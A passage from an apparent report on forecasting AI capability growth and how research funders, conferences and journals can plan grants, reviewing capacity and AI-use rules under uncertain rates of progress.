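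A planner can also express the range as dates, as with time horizons. The index reaches 195 in September 2027 at the fast rate, September 2028 at the middle rate and September 2030 at the slow rate. A funder whose project depends on models of that strength can see that they might arrive a year earlier or two years later than expected.

### When the reference models are old

Any range based on past models depends on future models resembling them in some way. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), from LASR Labs and others, shows how badly a prediction can fail when they don't. The researchers wanted to estimate a model's ability on hard tasks from its correct answers to easy ones. They had a language model judge which of two correct answers came from the more capable model. They calibrated these judgments on older models of known ability, then used them to place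 newer models on the same scale.

For science tasks and models from early 2026, the average squared error was 0.25 with reference models from late 2025, 0.47 with those from early 2025, and 10.39 with those from 2023. The last figure corresponds to a typical error of 3.2 units. That is larger than the whole gap between GPT-4 and the strongest of the 2026 models, about 2.7 units, so the 2023 reference models were useless for this purpose.

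The judge in the study read answers from models that already existed, so the study did not forecast the future. Errors also grew when the researchers used newer models to estimate older ones. Errors therefore seem to grow because the models differ more, and lead time matters because it usually increases that difference.

The judge's largest errors in mathematics came with the first reasoning models, which used a new method. When calibrated on models from late 2024, the judge placed them 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. Their average squared error was 6.2, compared with 0.24 for other models from the same half-year. Hiding the written reasoning from the judge removed only about half of the error. A forecaster who estimates K from years without such a change in method will get a range too narrow for years that include one. This is more likely to matter at four years than at two, because a new method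 has more time to appear and spread.

### The record of technology forecasting

Reviews of older forecasts offer a check that doesn't depend on the short history of language models. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) looked at nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the lead time made a significant difference to accuracy. Expert forecasts were the most accurate about whether something would happen, and quantitative forecasts were the most accurate about when.

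*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the success rates from that review. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the lead time before or after the predicted date. For a forecast four years ahead, that means within about 14 months. The success rate was only 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for those 11 or more years ahead.

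Forecasts succeeded about as often at one to five years as at six to ten, even though the error allowed for a success grows with lead time, so typical errors must have grown roughly in proportion to lead time. If the errors followed a bell curve, a 90% range would extend almost a full lead time on either side of the predicted date. An event predicted for four years from now could then happen anywhere from almost immediately to about eight years from now. Forecasts about computers did better than most, so this range may be somewhat too wide for AI.

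Kott and Perconti's own results look much better. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and had ten senior US Army scientists grade them. The average accuracy was 76%, with 87% for information technologies and 65% for physical ones. But the graders judged only whether a technology existed by 2020, so one that arrived in 2005 still counted as a success. Kott and Perconti also excluded vague forecasts and removed caveats from the rest. The forecasters often identified the right technologies, but the 76% figure is weak evidence of how well they predicted the timing.

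Forecasts about information technologies also did better in Albright's (2002) *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, which reviewed 100 forecasts made in 1967 for the rest of the century. Fewer than half were good and timely, but Kott and Perconti report that about 80% of those about computers and communications were. Albright attributes this to steady improvements in cost and capability that were already visible in 1967. This favours trend projections for AI, as long as the trend is well established.

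Kott and Perconti didn't count technologies that arrived without anyone forecasting them, and they consider these omissions as serious as false predictions. Ranges for known benchmarks likewise leave out abilities that no test measures yet.

### Correcting for past errors

Many forecasts of benchmark scores since 2021 were too low, but shifting new ones upward to compensate can count the same acceleration twice. In September 2024, a forecaster who extended the previous year's gain of 10.8 points would have predicted 158 for September 2026. That would have been almost nine points too low, or 4.4 points a year. The average gain over those two years was 15.2 points a year, so a forecaster who now projects that rate has already corrected the mistake. If she adds another 4.4 points a year, her projection for 2030 rises from 228 to 245. This assumes that the pace will increase again by as much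 as it did before. She may be right, but she would need evidence of a further speed-up other than the old error.

A correction should also be smaller when the past errors are few or share a cause. If the misses vary with a standard deviation of S, and lasting biases of about size B are plausible, a standard statistical rule is to correct this share of the average miss:

share to correct = B² / (B² + S²/n)

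Here n is the number of independent misses. Suppose a group's forecasts were eight points too low on average, with S at eight points and B at five. With ten independent misses, the group should correct 80% of the average error, or 6.4 points. If all ten misses came from the same two advances, n is closer to two, and the correction falls to 3.5 points. The group has to guess B, but even a rough guess is better than treating ten related misses as independent.

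The correction must also come from forecasts of the same kind. The surveys were mostly too low, but *AI 2027* was already too fast, so an upward shift based on the surveys would have made it worse. Forecasts of other technologies give no general reason for an upward shift either. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, and Farmer and Lafond also found no bias in their tests.

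A forecaster who has just raised her forecasts because several earlier ones were too low may no longer have that bias. If so, a reader who raises them further will overshoot. The correction should therefore use errors from her current method, if enough of its forecasts have come due.

When outcomes keep exceeding a forecaster's ranges, she can raise the top of the range without moving the median. The mixture above does this through its fast case. Its median for 2030 is 223, almost the same as the random walk's 222, but its mean is 230 and its upper end is far higher. If the fast case doesn't happen, her range will have been too wide at the top, but her central projection may still be good. Shifting the median instead would make every forecast worse if the old bias had already gone.

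## How funders and journals can plan with projections

A range as wide as 183 to 261 points on Epoch's index for 2030 can still guide a decision, because a planner only needs to know whether any outcome within it would change her plan. If a field station is worth building at both ends of the range, a funder can build it without knowing how fast models will improve. A four-year data-entry contract might make sense at one end and waste most of the money at the other, so it needs more thought.

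### Five steps from a range to a decision

1. Name the decision and the date after which changing it becomes expensive. For a grant, this is often the day the group signs employment contracts, which can be months after the award.
2. List the tasks that the decision depends on. A view on whether AI will transform biology does not help a funder decide whether to pay three people to label images until 2030.
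3. Give each task a range at the dates that matter, corrected for the kind of work.
4. Compare the possible actions at a slow, a middling and a fast pace, and prefer one that gives an acceptable result at all three.
5. Write down the triggers (results that would change the plan), who will check for them and when, and what the funder will then do.

A trigger has to be specific enough that people who would lose money by it can't dispute whether it has been met. An outsider can check whether "an agent finds at least 95% of the eligible trials in each of ten reviews that the group has already completed", whereas people would argue about "models can do literature reviews" after every new release. Plans also need fixed review dates, because a benchmark named in a trigger may saturate and nobody will think to list every important change.

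### Choosing a plan without knowing the pace

In robust decision making, a planner starts with the plans rather than with the most likely future. She looks for futures in which each plan would fail badly, then changes the plan or picks one that fails less badly. In the table's illustrative example, a health funder compares how many evidence reviews each plan would produce over four years on the same budget. The last column shows how far each plan can fall behind the best plan for the same pace of progress.

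| Plan | Slow pace | Recent pace | Fast pace | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire reviewers for four years | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rely on agents from the start | 40 | 130 | 200 | 60 |
| Hire for two years, then decide | 90 | 125 | 170 | 30 |

Hiring for two years comes within 30 reviews of the best plan at every pace, though it is never the best plan itself. A funder who gives the slow pace a 10% chance and the fast pace 40% would expect about ten more reviews from relying on agents. She would have to decide whether ten extra reviews are worth a 10% risk of getting only 40.

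Planners can calculate the largest shortfall without probabilities, so it is useful with the scenarios that official bodies publish. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, describes four scenarios, from stalled to accelerated progress. These scenarios informed the International AI Safety Report 2026, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, so a planner should not count the scenarios and the safety report as independent views. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK Government Office for Science, has five scenarios, grouped by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. They also differ in matters that trend lines do not cover, such as public trust and cooperation between countries.

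An earlier edition, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, warns that its scenarios "are not predictions" and recommends using them to find a plan that works under a range of conditions. A funder can do this by replacing the three paces in the table with the three groups of scenarios.

### When waiting is worth its cost

Hiring for two years works well because the funder can make part of the decision later, when she knows more. Suppose she can commit £1 million to four years of manual image labelling, or £500,000 now and the rest after a review in two years. If there is a 40% chance that software will make the second half unnecessary, splitting the commitment saves £200,000 on average. Shorter contracts might add £50,000 in recruitment and staff turnover costs. Splitting is then worthwhile if the chance of not needing the second half is above 10%.

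A wide range for 2030 can still be enough to act on, despite objections to the contrary. The funder in this example would do the same thing whether the chance was 20% or 60%, because both are above her 10% threshold. If her range ran from 5% to 60%, it would include the threshold and she would need better evidence, but only about that one task.

Waiting helps a funder only if she could learn something by the later date that would change her mind. It does harm when work takes time to build up. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) argues that money is worth more to organisations now than in two years because they need time to hire and plan.

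### A four-year grant that starts in 2027

Suppose a funder gives a university group £2 million from January 2027 to find soil bacteria that help wheat survive drought. All figures in this example are illustrative. The ranges are judgments about how much of each kind of work agents could take over. Their low ends assume slow progress and a long delay between test results and real work.

| Work | Budget | Agents' share by end of 2028 | Agents' share by end of 2030 |
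|---|---|---|---|
| Searching and screening papers | £200,000 | 50–90% | 70–95% |
| Writing and running analysis code | £500,000 | 20–70% | 40–95% |
| Drafting papers and reports | £200,000 | 20–60% | 30–90% |
| Choosing bacteria and designing trials | £200,000 | 0–30% | 10–70% |
| Greenhouse and field trials | £700,000 | 0–5% | 0–20% |
| Checking results and documenting data | £200,000 | 10–40% | 20–70% |

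Agents could take over work that accounts for 13–41% of the budget by the end of the second year and 23–63% by the end of the fourth. These ranges assume that all tasks fall at the low end of their estimates together or at the high end together, which is roughly right if the same pace of progress drives them all.

The funder can commit all four years of the £1.1 million for trials, design and checking. At the start, she also releases half of the £900,000 for screening, code and drafting, and in autumn 2028 she decides how the group should spend the other £450,000. The group gets that money either way, but if agents can do the analysis, it pays for more field sites and more checking. So the group can still offer four-year contracts to people who are willing to change tasks.

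The decision in 2028 needs a trigger. The group could set aside 60 past analyses whose results it has already checked, and give agents 30 of them in spring 2028 and the rest in autumn. If an agent completes at least 24 without help each time, the group would move the money. An agent with a true success rate of 70% has a 16% chance of passing one test by luck, but less than a 3% chance of passing both. An agent with a true rate of 90% would pass both about 95% of the time.

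Field trials should start immediately, because four years contain only four growing seasons however good the models become. Measurements from particular soils also keep their value, since a model can't produce them by reasoning and better agents can learn more from them. Faster analysis makes the greenhouse more valuable too. If the greenhouse can test 100 bacteria a year, half its places stay empty when the group proposes 50, but 500 good candidates from agents would take five years to test.

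The argument for funding the checking of results is similar. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders, and recommends preparing datasets for agents to use. Google DeepMind develops such agents, so it has an interest in predicting this wave. Researchers who met public funders in Ottawa in November 2025 had broader concerns, but they also wanted scientists to learn to debug AI results and demand evidence for them. According to the *2025 Research 7+ Meeting Report* from NSERC, Canada's science and engineering funder, they thought investing in people would bring a higher return than investing in hardware or individual models.

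### Few funders plan from forecasts

Coefficient Giving is a clear example of a funder that uses capability forecasts. It committed $168 million to AI safety work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, partly because many experts now expect transformative AI sooner. One team works only on what to do if such AI arrives within a few years, while the other AI teams plan for a range of possible dates. Coefficient Giving believes most of its work would be worth doing even if progress took longer.

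Coefficient Giving has also made its decisions faster, approving one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. A funder that can decide in weeks has less need to forecast what models will do next year. But its change of direction had a downside for applicants. Staff explain in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that as their expected dates moved earlier, they spent more time recruiting people to fill gaps and closed an open call for proposals. Coefficient Giving's announcement also doesn't specify a result that would lead it to slow down again.

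ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, is paying for evidence before it makes larger decisions. ARIA (2025) wanted to learn whether "AI Scientists", systems meant to carry out the whole research process, would progress as quickly as coding tools had. ARIA's *AI Scientist* reports 245 applications. Each applicant had to name a base problem they were confident their system could solve and a harder extension problem. If the systems solved the base problems but failed on the extensions, the results would help show where the systems' limits lie. Other funders could copy this design for their own triggers.

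Public funders have mostly used projections as a warning. In the Ottawa report, Mark Daley of NSERC poses a "thought experiment" about what would happen to multi-year funding cycles if AI's research capability doubled every seven months. The funders then proposed non-binding joint projects on exchanging staff, sharing data and using AI responsibly, none of which depends on a forecast of what models will do by a given date.

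### More applications and new rules

Most new rules at funding agencies respond to the applications already arriving. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications to 12 funders rose 17% from 2022 to 2024 and 57% from 2022 to 2025, which implies growth of 34% from 2024 to 2025. The rise since 2022 ranged from 14% for one British fellowship scheme to 142% for a European one. James Wilsdon and Geraint Rees, who did the analysis, think AI played a significant part but accept that there could be other explanations.

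Better writing also makes proposals harder to rank. In RoRI's *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding*, Wilsdon and Rees argue that AI improves the weakest proposals and leaves the best unchanged. Suppose the apparent quality of proposals has a standard deviation of two points, and reviewers' errors have a standard deviation of one. Then 80% of the variance in scores comes from differences between proposals. If AI halves the spread in quality, that share falls to 50%, even though reviewers are as accurate as before.

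The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) limited each principal investigator to six applications a year from September 2025. It had evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round (NIH, 2025). It also refuses applications that AI has substantially developed, and can suspend or end a grant if it discovers after the award that AI was used this way.

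The cap affects few investigators and has not prevented record volumes. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 applications under review for January 2027, with more to come. The previous record was 33,640. NIH does not attribute the rise to AI. Its committees will discuss 30–35% of applications instead of the usual half, about the number they would normally discuss from a pool of 23,000.

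British funders allow more AI use. The Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*, revised in June 2026, allows applicants to use AI to develop ideas, analyse data and improve their English, but not to generate a whole section without human involvement. Reviewers may not put confidential applications into generative AI tools, and people make the final decisions.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a member of that group, began introducing eight measures in October 2026. UKRI will let its staff reject some applications before review, and will compare AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made. It will also make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants assess each other's proposals. This last measure works well even when the number of applications is hard to predict, because the number of reviewers grows with it.

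### Conference rules and how organisers enforce them

Submissions to AI conferences are growing faster. AAAI, a large general AI conference, received about 15,000 for 2025 and more than 30,000 for 2026. Its organisers needed over 28,000 people to handle the 2026 submissions, nearly three times as many as the year before.

ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, limits each author to 20 submissions for 2027, or one if the author has never published at a major conference in the field. In October 2025, the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review.

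For its 2026 conference, ICLR required people to disclose their use of language models and held them responsible for the results. It enforced this mainly by looking for reviews that a model had probably written and for references to nonexistent papers (ICLR, 2026). The detection company Pangram judged 21% of ICLR's 75,800 reviews to be fully AI-generated, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). A similar test of reviews from 2022 classed nearly all as human-written, so false alarms are unlikely to explain much of the 21%.

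ICML, another machine-learning conference, had two sets of rules for reviewers in 2026. One banned the use of language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban broke it in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. ICML rejected 497 papers because of these violations. The organisers did not use general AI-text detectors and checked each case by hand, so the 1% is better seen as a minimum than as evidence that ICML's reviewers were far more honest than ICLR's.

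NeurIPS required humans to write the final text of papers in its 2026 position paper track. It decided to reject 178 submissions (18.4%) and to request evidence of human work for another 123. Almost a third of submissions therefore needed action, a lot of work for a track with fewer than 1,000 papers.

### Trials of AI reviewers

In the largest trial, AAAI gave each of 22,977 papers one labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages, then criticised and revised its own draft. It finished in under a day and cost less than $1 per paper. The AI reviews contained no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

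In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But AI reviews also contained more technical errors and put more emphasis on minor faults. About half of the committee members thought the AI had missed points that a person would have caught, and only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly.

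The survey was voluntary, and respondents knew which review came from AI. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, possibly in part because those reviews could not include a low score.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors planted in published papers, one at a time. The full system found 64% of them, while the same kind of model given a single instruction found 43%. The system caught 76% of errors in correctness but only 45% of errors about significance. These rates don't account for false alarms, and a language model both planted the errors and judged whether the reviews had found them. The trial supports using AI as an extra check for technical errors, but not letting it decide which papers matter.

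Earlier trials were narrower. Biswas and colleagues mention an assistant that helped authors complete a checklist at NeurIPS in 2024, and a randomised study at ICLR in 2025 in which a model gave reviewers feedback. In 2026 NeurIPS designed an experiment that randomly assigns reviewers to work without a model, with a model and little guidance, or with a model and structured guidance. Random assignment can show whether the model changes the reviews, which AAAI's survey could not.

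### A reviewing policy for two growth rates

Suppose a conference receives 10,000 submissions and doesn't know whether that number will grow by 20% or 60% a year. AAAI's submissions roughly doubled in one year, so 60% is not extreme.

| | Now | After three years at 20% | After three years at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,000 | 17,280 | 40,960 |
| Reviews, at three per paper | 30,000 | 51,840 | 122,880 |
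| Reviewers, at six reviews each | 5,000 | 8,640 | 20,480 |
| Reviews, if only the best 40% get all three | 18,000 | 31,104 | 73,728 |

In the last row, every paper gets one review and the most promising 40% get two more, an average of 1.8 per paper. At 20% growth, this keeps the total close to today's 30,000 reviews. At 60% growth, it still requires almost two and a half times as many, so a two-step process alone is not enough.

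The conference could also require three reviews of other papers for each submission with an experienced author. If 70% of submissions have such an author, this would provide an average of 2.1 reviews per paper. That is too few if every paper needs three, but enough for the two-step process however fast submissions grow. With 41,000 submissions, authors would supply about 86,000 reviews and the conference would need 74,000.

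The two-step process could have its own trigger and start only when submissions pass 20,000. Submissions would pass that number in the second year at 60% growth, but not within three years at 20%. Below 20,000, volunteers would write the missing 0.9 reviews per paper. That is at most 18,000 reviews, which would take 3,000 people.

This policy solves the shortage of reviews but could lower their quality. A single reviewer would decide whether most papers are accepted, and authors who review only because they must may have a model do it for them. Organisers could send 200 papers a year to two separate sets of reviewers and agree in advance to add a second review to the first round if the two sets' decisions match less often than before. An AI review of every paper could also flag technical points that the first reviewer missed, and at AAAI's cost it would add less than $41,000.

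### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

The volume of new mathematics manuscripts rose suddenly on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 groups of related results and came from about 4,000 problems. Most results took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many proofs, but about half of the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

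Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but OpenAI found these errors itself, and outside mathematicians had hardly begun to read the manuscripts.

Reading everything would take far longer than producing it did. If, for illustration, two referees spent 40 hours on each manuscript, reading the release would take about 58,000 hours, or 29 years of work for one person. At three hours per problem, the model would have needed only 12,000 hours even for all 4,000 problems.

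Mathematicians disagreed about the release. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had proved the release's result on the Riemann zeta function would get "an instant Fields Medal" (quoted in *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Hindustan Times). The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to publish AI-generated mathematical writing, urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, in The Indian Express, reports that the association also pointed out that the advisory group OpenAI had consulted began its advice by saying companies should not test advanced problems on internal models. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, in International Business Times, reports that the advisory group has not endorsed the findings.

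Journals seem not to have responded formally. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a journal editor, a senior colleague of the writer, on a paper about one of his favourite problems. He found the paper unintelligible and said that if he had received it as an editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin".

A journal could prepare for the next model release by making submitters do more of the checking. It could require a Lean proof where one is feasible, an independent check that the code states the right theorem, and a named person who can explain the argument. The journal's own work would then grow much more slowly than the number of proofs. But the rule would exclude correct results that nobody can yet explain, so the journal might list those separately as verified but unexplained.

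### Outdated rules, unequal burdens and forecasts that change behaviour

Funders' rules about AI can go out of date soon after they are published. SBRI Healthcare's *Acceptable use of AI in an SBRI Application Process* (2026) took effect in July 2026 and is next due for review in July 2028. At the recent pace, Epoch's index would rise 28 points over those two years, twice the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

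Rules last longer if they don't depend on what models can do. ICLR's requirement that authors answer for every claim will make as much sense in 2029 as it does now, and so will NIH's limit of six applications. A ban that relies on detecting AI text will become harder to enforce as models write better, and Wilsdon and Rees think such bans are probably unenforceable already. The Australian Research Council has promised to update its 2026 policy as AI develops, according to Digital Watch's *Generative AI policy updated by Australian Research Council*. It would be easier to hold a funder to such a promise if its policy included a yearly review date and a trigger for earlier changes.

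This kind of planning also burdens poorer institutions more. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* shows that this large California university added its own certification step to comply with NIH's rule. A small college may have nobody to do such work. Running 30 test tasks on a model as expensive as Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $800 at the price Artificial Analysis reports, but preparing and checking them would cost far more in staff time.

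Some remedies for overload add to the inequality. Wilsdon and Rees want funders to give more weight to researchers' track records, and RoRI acknowledges that this kind of assessment could favour people who have already succeeded. ICLR's one-paper limit also burdens newcomers. Funders could reduce the burden by running shared tests for each field and publishing the results, so that a small department can use a trigger without building its own test. They could also reserve some grants for first-time applicants and check each year whether the success rates of poorer institutions have fallen.

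Forecasts can also change what they predict. If funders expect models to write literature reviews by 2029 and stop training people to do it, models will write more of the reviews by then, whether or not they are good enough. The predicted increase in use will have happened partly because funders acted on the forecast, and fewer people will be able to spot the errors. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If a conference expects 41,000 papers and limits submissions, it may receive 15,000, and the forecast will look wrong even though it prompted the limit.

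Planners can partly address this by stating the policy a forecast assumes, such as "41,000 submissions if there is no limit". They can also base triggers on tests of what models do rather than on what other institutions expect. A funder that keeps training reviewers until an agent passes the funder's own tests is less likely to create the reviewer shortage it was trying to plan for.
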